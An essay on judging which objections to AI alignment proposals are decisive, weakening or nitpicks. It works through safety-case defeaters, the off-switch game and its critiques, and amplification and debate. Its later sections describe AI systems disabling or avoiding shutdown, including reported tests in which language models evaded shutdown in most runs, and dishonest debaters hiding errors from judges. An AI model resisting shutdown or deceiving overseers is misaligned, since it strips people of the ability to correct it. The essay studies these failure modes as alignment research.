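# Decisive Objections and Nitpicks in the Criticism of AI Alignment Proposals

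## What makes an objection decisive

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from causing serious harm. An alignment proposal is a method for doing so and an argument that the method keeps a system safe. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more common. The argument for its safety is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, the model will behave harmlessly more often. This holds only if raters can recognise good answers, and critics doubt they will be able to once models know far more than they do.

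Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and found that each could fail under at least one condition. A critic who finds a flaw therefore still has to show how much it matters. Researchers disagree about this even when they accept the same facts, and some have considered a flaw fatal when others saw it as one more subproblem to solve.

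If a decisive objection is correct, the proposal cannot do what its authors claim, or can do it only with drawbacks they could not accept. A weakening objection lowers confidence in the proposal or narrows its scope, but the main claim stands. A nitpick, even if correct, does not affect whether the main claim holds. An objection's severity is separate from its truth. A critic can correctly identify a wrong number and still have only a nitpick, or raise an objection that would be decisive if correct but is mistaken.

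Engineers have sorted objections for decades. Companies in the nuclear, aerospace and car industries write safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers call an objection to such a case a defeater, a term philosophers also use.

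### Load-bearing premises

A premise is load-bearing if the argument no longer supports its conclusion without it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a draft safety case about criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. The developer would claim that if someone uses the model for a new type of attack, it can detect this and take the model offline within seven days. Three premises support the claim: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the shutdown takes one day. These add up to exactly seven days, so a critic who shows that detection takes two days, with the other steps unchanged, has refuted the claim, even though a one-day error sounds small.

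In an argument like this, where every premise has to hold, small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues counted seven components in the fragment and calculated that 95% confidence in the result requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, if the doubts are independent.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the rule that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. So when several separate arguments support a proposal, a critic may refute one of them completely without defeating the proposal.

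Some false premises do no harm. Engineers routinely simplify, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. Pointing out that such a premise is not literally true is a nitpick unless the critic also shows that it is not true enough for that decision.

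*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to design a form on which critics must record the reason for a challenge, the assumptions behind it, its severity and the conditions in which it applies, partly "to prevent frivolous challenges". In one example, the makers of a small drone say it can fly safely in the current wind, and a critic objects that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence at higher altitudes. Once the critic has written down the altitude, readers can see that the objection doesn't apply to low flights. Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two case studies but ran no user study, so they have no evidence yet that it helps reviewers judge severity.

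### The argument and its conclusion

An objection can ruin an argument without giving any reason to think its conclusion is false. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, seeing a black swan gives her a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom the listener trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She can no longer rely on Herbert's report, but Simon has given her no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

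Suppose a developer tests a model a thousand times, sees no sabotage and concludes that the model will not sabotage its work. A recording of the model sabotaging real work would rebut the conclusion. Proof that the model could tell the tests from real work would undercut it, because the model may still be harmless but the clean results would no longer show that it is.

Safety engineers often add a third category. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty log of the thousand tests. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon, whose challenge to Pollock's account is the subject of *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), contends that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the conclusion was based on. His point is a useful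 reminder for critics of alignment proposals to check whether the authors relied on the evidence under attack.

How much an undercutting objection matters depends on who has the burden of proof. In a research paper, it may only leave a promising idea unproven. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe. Under the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets, and every claim that depends on it, without support. An undercutting objection to a safety case can therefore block deployment even without evidence that the system is dangerous.

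The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew a parallel distinction in mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), he imagines a class discussing a theorem about polyhedra, solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. As a proof, the teacher proposes cutting one face out of the solid, stretching the rest flat as if it were rubber, and dividing it into triangles. With one face gone, the sum should now be 1. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time, each time losing either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. Neither removal changes the sum, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

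A pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the network, which takes away a face but no edge or corner, so that step of the proof is false. The theorem still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample, meaning that it refutes a step without necessarily refuting the theorem. Another pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Its sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. This is a global counterexample, which refutes the theorem itself.

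The pupils disagree about the nested cubes. One wants to give up the theorem. Another says the object is a monster, not a polyhedron, and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. The teacher answers that a counterexample can be objective criticism only if both sides agree on what the terms mean.

A review of a real safety case ran into the same difficulty. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that this model lacked at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) challenged the premise about stealth by citing two accidents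 that did great damage without any. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents are local counterexamples at most. They give no reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, and DeepMind could drop the stealth premise and rest the argument on situational awareness alone, though the reviewers found the evidence for that premise weak too. Whether the accidents are counterexamples at all depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom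 alone, but Knight Capital does not. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and probably neither accident meets that standard.

### Repairs and what they cost

A repair changes the proposal to remove the flaw, but the proposal may lose something in the change. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and testing safety cases, allow two answers to a potential defeater. The developer can show on closer analysis that it is not a defeater, or can adjust the system or the argument until it no longer applies. Some doubts remain after both, and the developer then has to assess the remaining risk and accept it openly.

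Lakatos's teacher first repairs his proof by adding one word, so that only *boundary* triangles, those at the edge of the network, are removed. A pupil then finds an order of removal in which that fails too. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists, and another pupil objects that he no longer says how to find it, though nothing so far has counted against the theorem itself. A critic who is told that a flaw has an easy fix should test the fix as hard as the original.

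Alignment proposals often require developers to give up performance. Dung and Mai use the common term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe. Their extreme case is a plan to build only AI systems at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the plan is hopeless because too many people would gain from building better ones. A less extreme case is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not act in the world. Dung and Mai found that it avoids most of the failure conditions they examined. But they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so they expect companies not to adopt it. They add that a publicly funded project might be able to accept the lower capability. The objection that Scientist AI gives up too much capability could therefore be decisive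 against a plan for private companies but only weaken a plan for a public laboratory.

### The standard of success

The standard of success is what a proposal must achieve to count as working. It may be safety in every plausible case or an acceptable risk for one model in one setting, and the choice determines which objections can be decisive. A single realistic attack refutes a developer's claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The same attack may be consistent with the second claim.

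Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software set how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A critic and a developer who argue about severity may just be using different thresholds.

Whether an objection is decisive also depends on the period the claim covers. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect early safety cases to rest on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to do serious damage. They expect this argument to stop working as models improve. The objection that the next model will be stronger may be decisive against a claim about the method, but it is irrelevant to a claim about the current model. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate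 on deployment, whereas engineers in older industries follow a system from early development until they retire it. By their standard, a safety case that doesn't cover what happens after release has a serious gap.

### Three safeguards and three objections

A hypothetical developer puts three safeguards around a model. Each fails to stop a dangerous action 10% of the time, and harm follows only if all three fail on the same action. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The developer tolerates a 1% risk and concludes that the system is safe enough. The example assumes for now that no practical repair exists.

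Objection A is that one safeguard fails 20% of the time. This doubles the total risk to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. The conclusion still stands, so the objection weakens the argument but isn't decisive. Even if that safeguard never worked, the total would only reach the 1% limit.

Objection B is that a common cause, say a stolen administrator password, defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time. In the other 95% they fail independently as before. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, about 5.1%, and the objection is decisive. It refutes the assumption of independence, which developers can easily leave unstated, though the three 10% figures can still describe ordinary operation. Gregory Currie, writing on Lakatos, describes this pattern in mathematics, where a global counterexample that contradicts none of the stated premises must contradict a hidden one. The repair is to state the hidden premise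 as a condition of the theorem. Here the condition would be that nothing disables all the safeguards at once, which the developer would then have to ensure.

A more cautious critic might say only that nobody has checked whether the safeguards' failures have common causes. This objection undercuts the argument without rebutting the conclusion, because the true figure could still be 0.1%. It could also be as high as 10%, the rate at which each safeguard fails alone. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures coincide perfectly.

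Objection C is that the developer's report gives the wrong number of test runs for an earlier model. The critic is right, but the objection is a nitpick because the argument doesn't depend on that number, and correcting it leaves the total at 0.1%.

Now let the tolerated risk be 0.15%, perhaps because the model will run in a more dangerous setting.

| Objection | Chance that all three safeguards fail | If the limit is 1% | If the limit is 0.15% |
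|---|---|---|---|
| A: one safeguard fails twice as often | 0.2% | Weakening | Decisive |
| B: a common cause defeats all three | about 5.1% | Decisive | Decisive |
| C: an unused figure is wrong | 0.1% | Nitpick | Nitpick |

Objection A has become decisive although the critic has found nothing new and the safeguards are the same.

Repairs can reverse these verdicts. If the developer can cut another safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 7%, the total after objection A falls to 0.14%, just inside the stricter limit, and A again counts as weakening. Against objection B, adding a fourth safeguard with the same 10% failure rate barely helps if the stolen password opens it too, because the total stays at about 5%. If the password does not open it and its failures are independent of everything else, the total drops to about 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit but is still more than three times the stricter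 one.

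## The off-switch game and the objection that learning ends deference

In the first real case, too, both sides accept the arithmetic. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proposes a way to remove this incentive. The robot in the paper aims only to give a human what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. If she reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want.

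The game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. This is an example of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing at the start what she values.

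### Why waiting pays

Suppose the human knows U and never makes a mistake. If the robot waits, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0. Averaged over the robot's probabilities, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Acting at once is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than either alternative:

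E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the bad case. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, she lets through 90% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6. Now suppose the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

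| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

The confident robot does better by ignoring a human who errs 10% of the time. Her mistaken vetoes would lose 0.99 on average, and her correct ones would save only 0.18. In this example, the robot stops waiting for her decision once her error rate passes about 2%. The threshold for the less confident robot is about 43%.

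Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value of the action, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Learning shrinks σ², which shrinks the first term. If the human sometimes errs at random, the second term doesn't vanish, and the incentive can turn negative. Designers can't simply keep the robot uncertain, because a robot much less confident than its evidence warrants is of little use.

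### The objection and the first reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the main objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it could also learn this by studying her. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. A robot that expects to reach that point has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now.

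In the numerical example, this adds a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, find out U by other means, and act only if U is positive. If the investigation is free and accurate, this option is worth 6, the same as waiting for a perfect human and 1.4 more than waiting for one who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described this option themselves. In their conclusion, they call it an important limitation that the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch.

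But the robot that takes the fourth option in this example does no harm, and it serves the human better than she would have served herself. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three of the original paper's four authors, makes this reply. It proves that if a robot has a correct model of an imperfect human, acting on its best estimate of her preferences serves her better on average than following every order. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best available.

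So the objection needs the further premise that the robot may finish learning and still be wrong. Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. When they try to shut it down, it asks what the colour is, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It learned the colour correctly, but people's true preferences were never among the possibilities it considered.

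Russell answered that this could happen only if the designers assigned zero probability to every other possibility. With a broader starting belief, the robot would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Russell also argued that staying switched on to observe people is an action, so the robot should ask before doing that too, unless it is sure that observing is harmless. This works with a perfect human, because the fourth option can at best tie with waiting, but the fourth option can beat waiting when the human makes mistakes.

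Yudkowsky replied that the robot stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can now write down. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but that AI still wouldn't let people correct it.

Alexander concluded that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds, and if not, Russell's does. This seems right, but the two sides also measure the model's error differently. Alexander compares the learned preferences with the true ones, and says the same problem arises even if they differ by only 0.1%. Russell measures how much value people lose when the AI maximises the learned preferences.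 If people still got 99.9% of the value they could have had, he thinks this would probably far exceed what they could achieve unaided. His reply doesn't cover learned preferences that are 99.9% right but leave out something essential, and an AI that maximised those could destroy most of what people value.

MIRI also objected that nobody knew how to build such a system with modern neural networks. That objection is now somewhat weaker because, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system named AssistanceZero can play assistance games in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. But goals in Minecraft are far easier to define than human preferences in general.

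### Preferences outside the robot's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example similar to the paperclip case. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. A programmer has also made a sign error with 10% probability, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

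The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and can still learn about it from the human. But it estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she says and ignores any instruction to shut down partway through. The bad value of θ occurs 5% of the time, and the action then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The human gains at most 2 in the other 95% of cases, so her average is negative whatever she does.

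The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here, since it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that this assumption defeats the purpose of an off switch, because people need the switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

The simulations by Milli and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the robot's model lacked some features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient. To detect missing features, they suggested having the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether its model would have led it to obey each of them had it been the first. A good model nearly always passes this test. If the model fails, the robot keeps obeying.

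Carey answered by describing a robot that records two different actions as the same one. The human keeps choosing the better action, so the robot predicts the recorded action perfectly and passes the test, but it then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order.

Even when the true preferences are among the possibilities, behaviour may not reveal them. Someone who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal, seeing one of those actions can't make the robot certain of the true goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that nobody can infer from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. A person who keeps smoking may enjoy it or be failing to quit, and the designers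 have to tell the robot how to interpret such cases.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that this brings back the problem the proposal was meant to avoid. The proposal leaves the robot uncertain about human preferences because designers can't write them down correctly. But if human signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to get right. In Neth's example, an assistant is 90% confident that its user wants an expensive hotel. If the user's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant books the hotel without asking. At an error rate of 2%, it would be willing to hear the answer but would book the hotel regardless.

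Alexander had similarly complained that uncertainty only moves the problem up a level. Russell replied that someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number still makes progress by writing an algorithm to find it. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences is progress towards an AI with the right goals, but denied that it is progress towards one that people can switch off.

### When the robot knows more than the human

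The theorem also depends on what the human and the robot know about the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, showed that a robot may bypass a perfectly rational human if each of them knows something the other doesn't.

In the paper's example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

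If the robot always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The robot has the right goal and the human makes no mistakes, yet under the best joint policy the robot sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. Their result means there is no general guarantee that the robot will wait, though in this example the human gains when it doesn't.

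### Repairs

Carey considers several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can reach an average of 0.9 despite the sign error. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the faulty version avoids them, and the average is negative again. Programmers could also compensate the robot for what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it, and thinks such a design is feasible.

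Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a repair along these lines. The robot has five separate objectives, weighted so that each outranks those after it: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round this robot always waits, even if the human is irrational or knows less than it does. A sign error in the task objective would no longer matter, as long as the task values stay within the limits the proof assumes, but a sign error in the waiting objective still would.

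Nayebi's robot gives up the benefit that Milli and colleagues wanted from a robot that can disobey. It would wait for the toddler too. In the file example, always waiting yields a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75, although the pair could reach 2 if the robot told the human which code it had. Nayebi also proves that a robot can be fully correctable and still do harm on average, and rules this out by assuming that the human switches the robot off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping.

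### Which claims the objection defeats

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that giving a robot an appropriate level of uncertainty about its goal leads to safer designs. The objection weakens this claim without refuting it. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, but one that is unsure still gains if its model is roughly correct and the human it works with is fairly reliable.

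Russell later presented the result as a step towards "provably beneficial AI". The objection is decisive against a guarantee that uncertainty alone will keep the switch working, because one realistic modelling error is enough to break that guarantee. In Carey's example, the error is just a wrong sign. Defenders could add the condition that the model contains no serious errors, but the guarantee would then cover only the cases where people least need a working switch.

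Yudkowsky accepts that a robot which learns human preferences correctly would be good for people even if they couldn't switch it off, and fully updated deference is no objection to that claim. But he doubts that anyone can write the learning rule. The results on missing features and ambiguous behaviour support his doubt, though they don't show that the task is impossible.

For a developer who wants only an acceptable level of risk, the force of the objection depends on how likely the serious errors are. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence of a coming catastrophe, so a robot that takes it into account will often prefer to stop. Critics would have to show that the robot will be badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's faulty robot is confused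 in this way, but Carey assumes the 10% chance of a sign error for the sake of the example.

Thorstad also discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models in the middle of a series of maths problems that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told the reason for the shutdown. This fits Thorstad's view that clear requests help, but it is weak evidence about the off-switch game, because nobody built these models to maximise a human's uncertain preferences and no serious harm was at stake.

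## Amplification and debate: one flaw, read as fatal or as fixable

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started an online discussion about disputes like the one between Yudkowsky and Russell, in which one side sees a flaw as fatal and the other sees it as a subproblem. One of his examples was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the researcher Paul Christiano's plan for using AI systems that people already trust to train more capable ones. Critics pointed out problems with IDA, and for a while Christiano thought he could solve them, but Yudkowsky thought he couldn't.

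Looking back, Greenblatt found it implausible that IDA with some improvements would yield a scalable solution, meaning one that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, especially if the resulting AI also had to compete with systems built less carefully. He was judging IDA by a worst-case standard, under which one plausible counterexample can defeat a proposal. He gave no argument for the verdict, and one reader asked him to say more about why IDA was unviable.

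Other commenters tried to explain this disagreement. One suspected that many people dismiss an idea after spending less than an hour trying to fix a flaw, and that many others insist they can still save an idea after failing for more than a year. The commenter added that people may reject others' ideas too easily and find it too hard to doubt their own. Another complained that the field has no good body of obstructions, meaning clear, widely accepted problems that defeat many proposals at once. Physicists, for example, can use the conservation of energy to reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying how it works.

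The time people have spent on a flaw is weak evidence of whether it can be fixed unless we also know what they achieved. A year of failed repairs may have left the flaw unchanged or reduced it to a few cases. Debate is a close relative of IDA and shares its main known flaw. Researchers have worked on debate since 2018, so there is a record to examine.

### How amplification works

Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* in 2018, and Paul Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. The agenda's ambitious goal is to let people build AI assistants, at any level of capability, that only try to help their operators and can compete with AI built without such care.

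A round of IDA begins with a person and an AI model too weak to be dangerous. In the amplification step, the person takes a question that neither could answer alone, splits it into smaller questions, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers. This team is more capable than the model alone, but slow and expensive, so in the distillation step developers train a new model to do the team's work faster. The new model becomes the helper in the next round.

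Beth Barnes, who has researched both IDA and debate, described the result on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a model that imitates an ever deeper tree of helpers. If each helper splits its question into ten, a tree six levels deep ends in a million small questions. A single model would learn to give the answer that the whole tree would produce.

Imitation loses details, and over a hundred rounds the losses could become serious. Christiano therefore didn't rely on imitation alone, although many readers thought he did. The amplified team also audits the new model at random, questions it closely about why it acted as it did, and penalises it severely for any sign of subversion. Developers keep the new model weaker than the team that trains it, so the team should be able to follow its reasoning. He also wanted each model to be corrigible, which here means extremely cautious about whether it is helping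 and quick to ask when unsure.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* admits that nobody knew how to make a model explain all of its reasoning in terms people can follow, or how to stop a team of well-meaning helpers from doing something none of them intended. In one example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers decides to aim for more views, and another, which doesn't know the purpose, raises the total by counting every view three times. Before critics attacked the plan's reliance on corrigibility, Christiano had also agreed that corrigibility might be impossible to learn safely or might not survive repeated rounds, and said this would make him far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

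### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky attacked that premise and two others in 2018. His first objection was that a model trained for some behaviour mostly matches it but departs from it in strange places. Image classifiers, for example, could already badly misread a picture that looked ordinary to a person. A very capable system would create many unusual situations through its own actions, and Yudkowsky didn't expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the departures.

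He also thought that deference to humans is an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared it to a superintelligence that is certain 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) but reasons perfectly about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but it would have to shield this one belief from everything it learned, and training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to produce it. He thought such training would also be very unlikely to produce a superintelligence that defers.

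The third objection concerned inspecting individual steps. A person who can talk about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential to intelligence, and much of what such learning produces never appears in words. An inspector would therefore have to judge steps such as "develop an intuition for Go". Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could tell whether such steps add up to a safe system would already know enough to build one without the rounds. If he is right, this objection is decisive, because inspection was supposed to keep the rounds safe.

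Christiano answered the first objection by proposing that developers keep training the model on the unusual situations as they arose. Some errors would remain, but the model only had to avoid irreversible ones, and it could leave a wide margin around those. He agreed that rare failures are a harder problem if a single one could lead the model to dismantle whatever was meant to correct it. He also argued that the method did not have to work on the first attempt, because researchers could test small versions whose failures would do little harm. He compared the project to writing an encryption program, which takes a lot of work at first but can then run with longer keys as computers get faster.

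Christiano put the chance that alignment is a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten. These estimates are closer than "fatal" and "fixable" suggest. Christiano added that losing this argument entirely wouldn't persuade him of MIRI's general position, because he already thought it quite possible that alignment would need continual, improvised work.

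Another commenter found a gap in the reasoning from one round to the next. Christiano wanted the amplified team to perform well on average, but such a team might still fail to notice that the one model it had just trained was malign. Christiano replied that about half of the team's tasks should be checking the current model, so a team that failed at this would not perform well on average. The commenter then asked what would happen if the checks succeeded in 99 of 100 training steps, since one malign model could still get through.

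Another objection applies to any plan that relies on many helpers. Extra helpers add little if they all fail together, just as extra safeguards add little if one stolen password defeats them all. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and one participant thought correlated errors were more likely than independent ones.

No experiment settled this exchange. Greenblatt later reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky, but that doesn't establish that Yudkowsky's reasons were right. The best-documented obstacle to IDA came from work on debate by Christiano's own side, two years after the exchange.

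### Debate and the hidden error

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and developers reward the winner. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. When one debater breaks its case into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they argue about that part. They repeat this until the disagreement is simple enough to judge. If each claim splits in two, ten rounds lead to 1,024 possible final claims, but the judge examines only one.

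This works if the honest debater knows which part to attack. The original proof guaranteed this by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. A judge with limited time could then settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes astronomically long. The inventors knew that real debaters would have limits, but hoped that AI systems would represent problems cleverly enough to find the weak points anyway.

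In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics questions in which people played all the roles. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The researchers responded by letting an opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued. Another trick was to claim 99.99% confidence when the honest figure was 98%. The overconfident debater would look better 98% of the time, so the researchers began to score the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins.

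They found no such repair for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps those are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Such arguments are easy to construct. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains enough false assumptions to support a false answer, but the debater has never had to find out which ones are false.

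Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. The honest debater can prove that the conclusion is false, but it can't reliably say which of the two claims is false unless it can factor the number. The researchers didn't think this example would make a real debate fail, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They found the physics arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

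Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false. If neither debater can say which one, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking ten different steps raises the chance only to 10%, and a 95% chance requires checking 95. If 25 of the steps were false, ten checks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Small doubts add up across steps, as they do in a safety case, so in a 100-step argument the judge would need to be far more than 99% sure of each step. In the honest physics arguments, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident about a final claim. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

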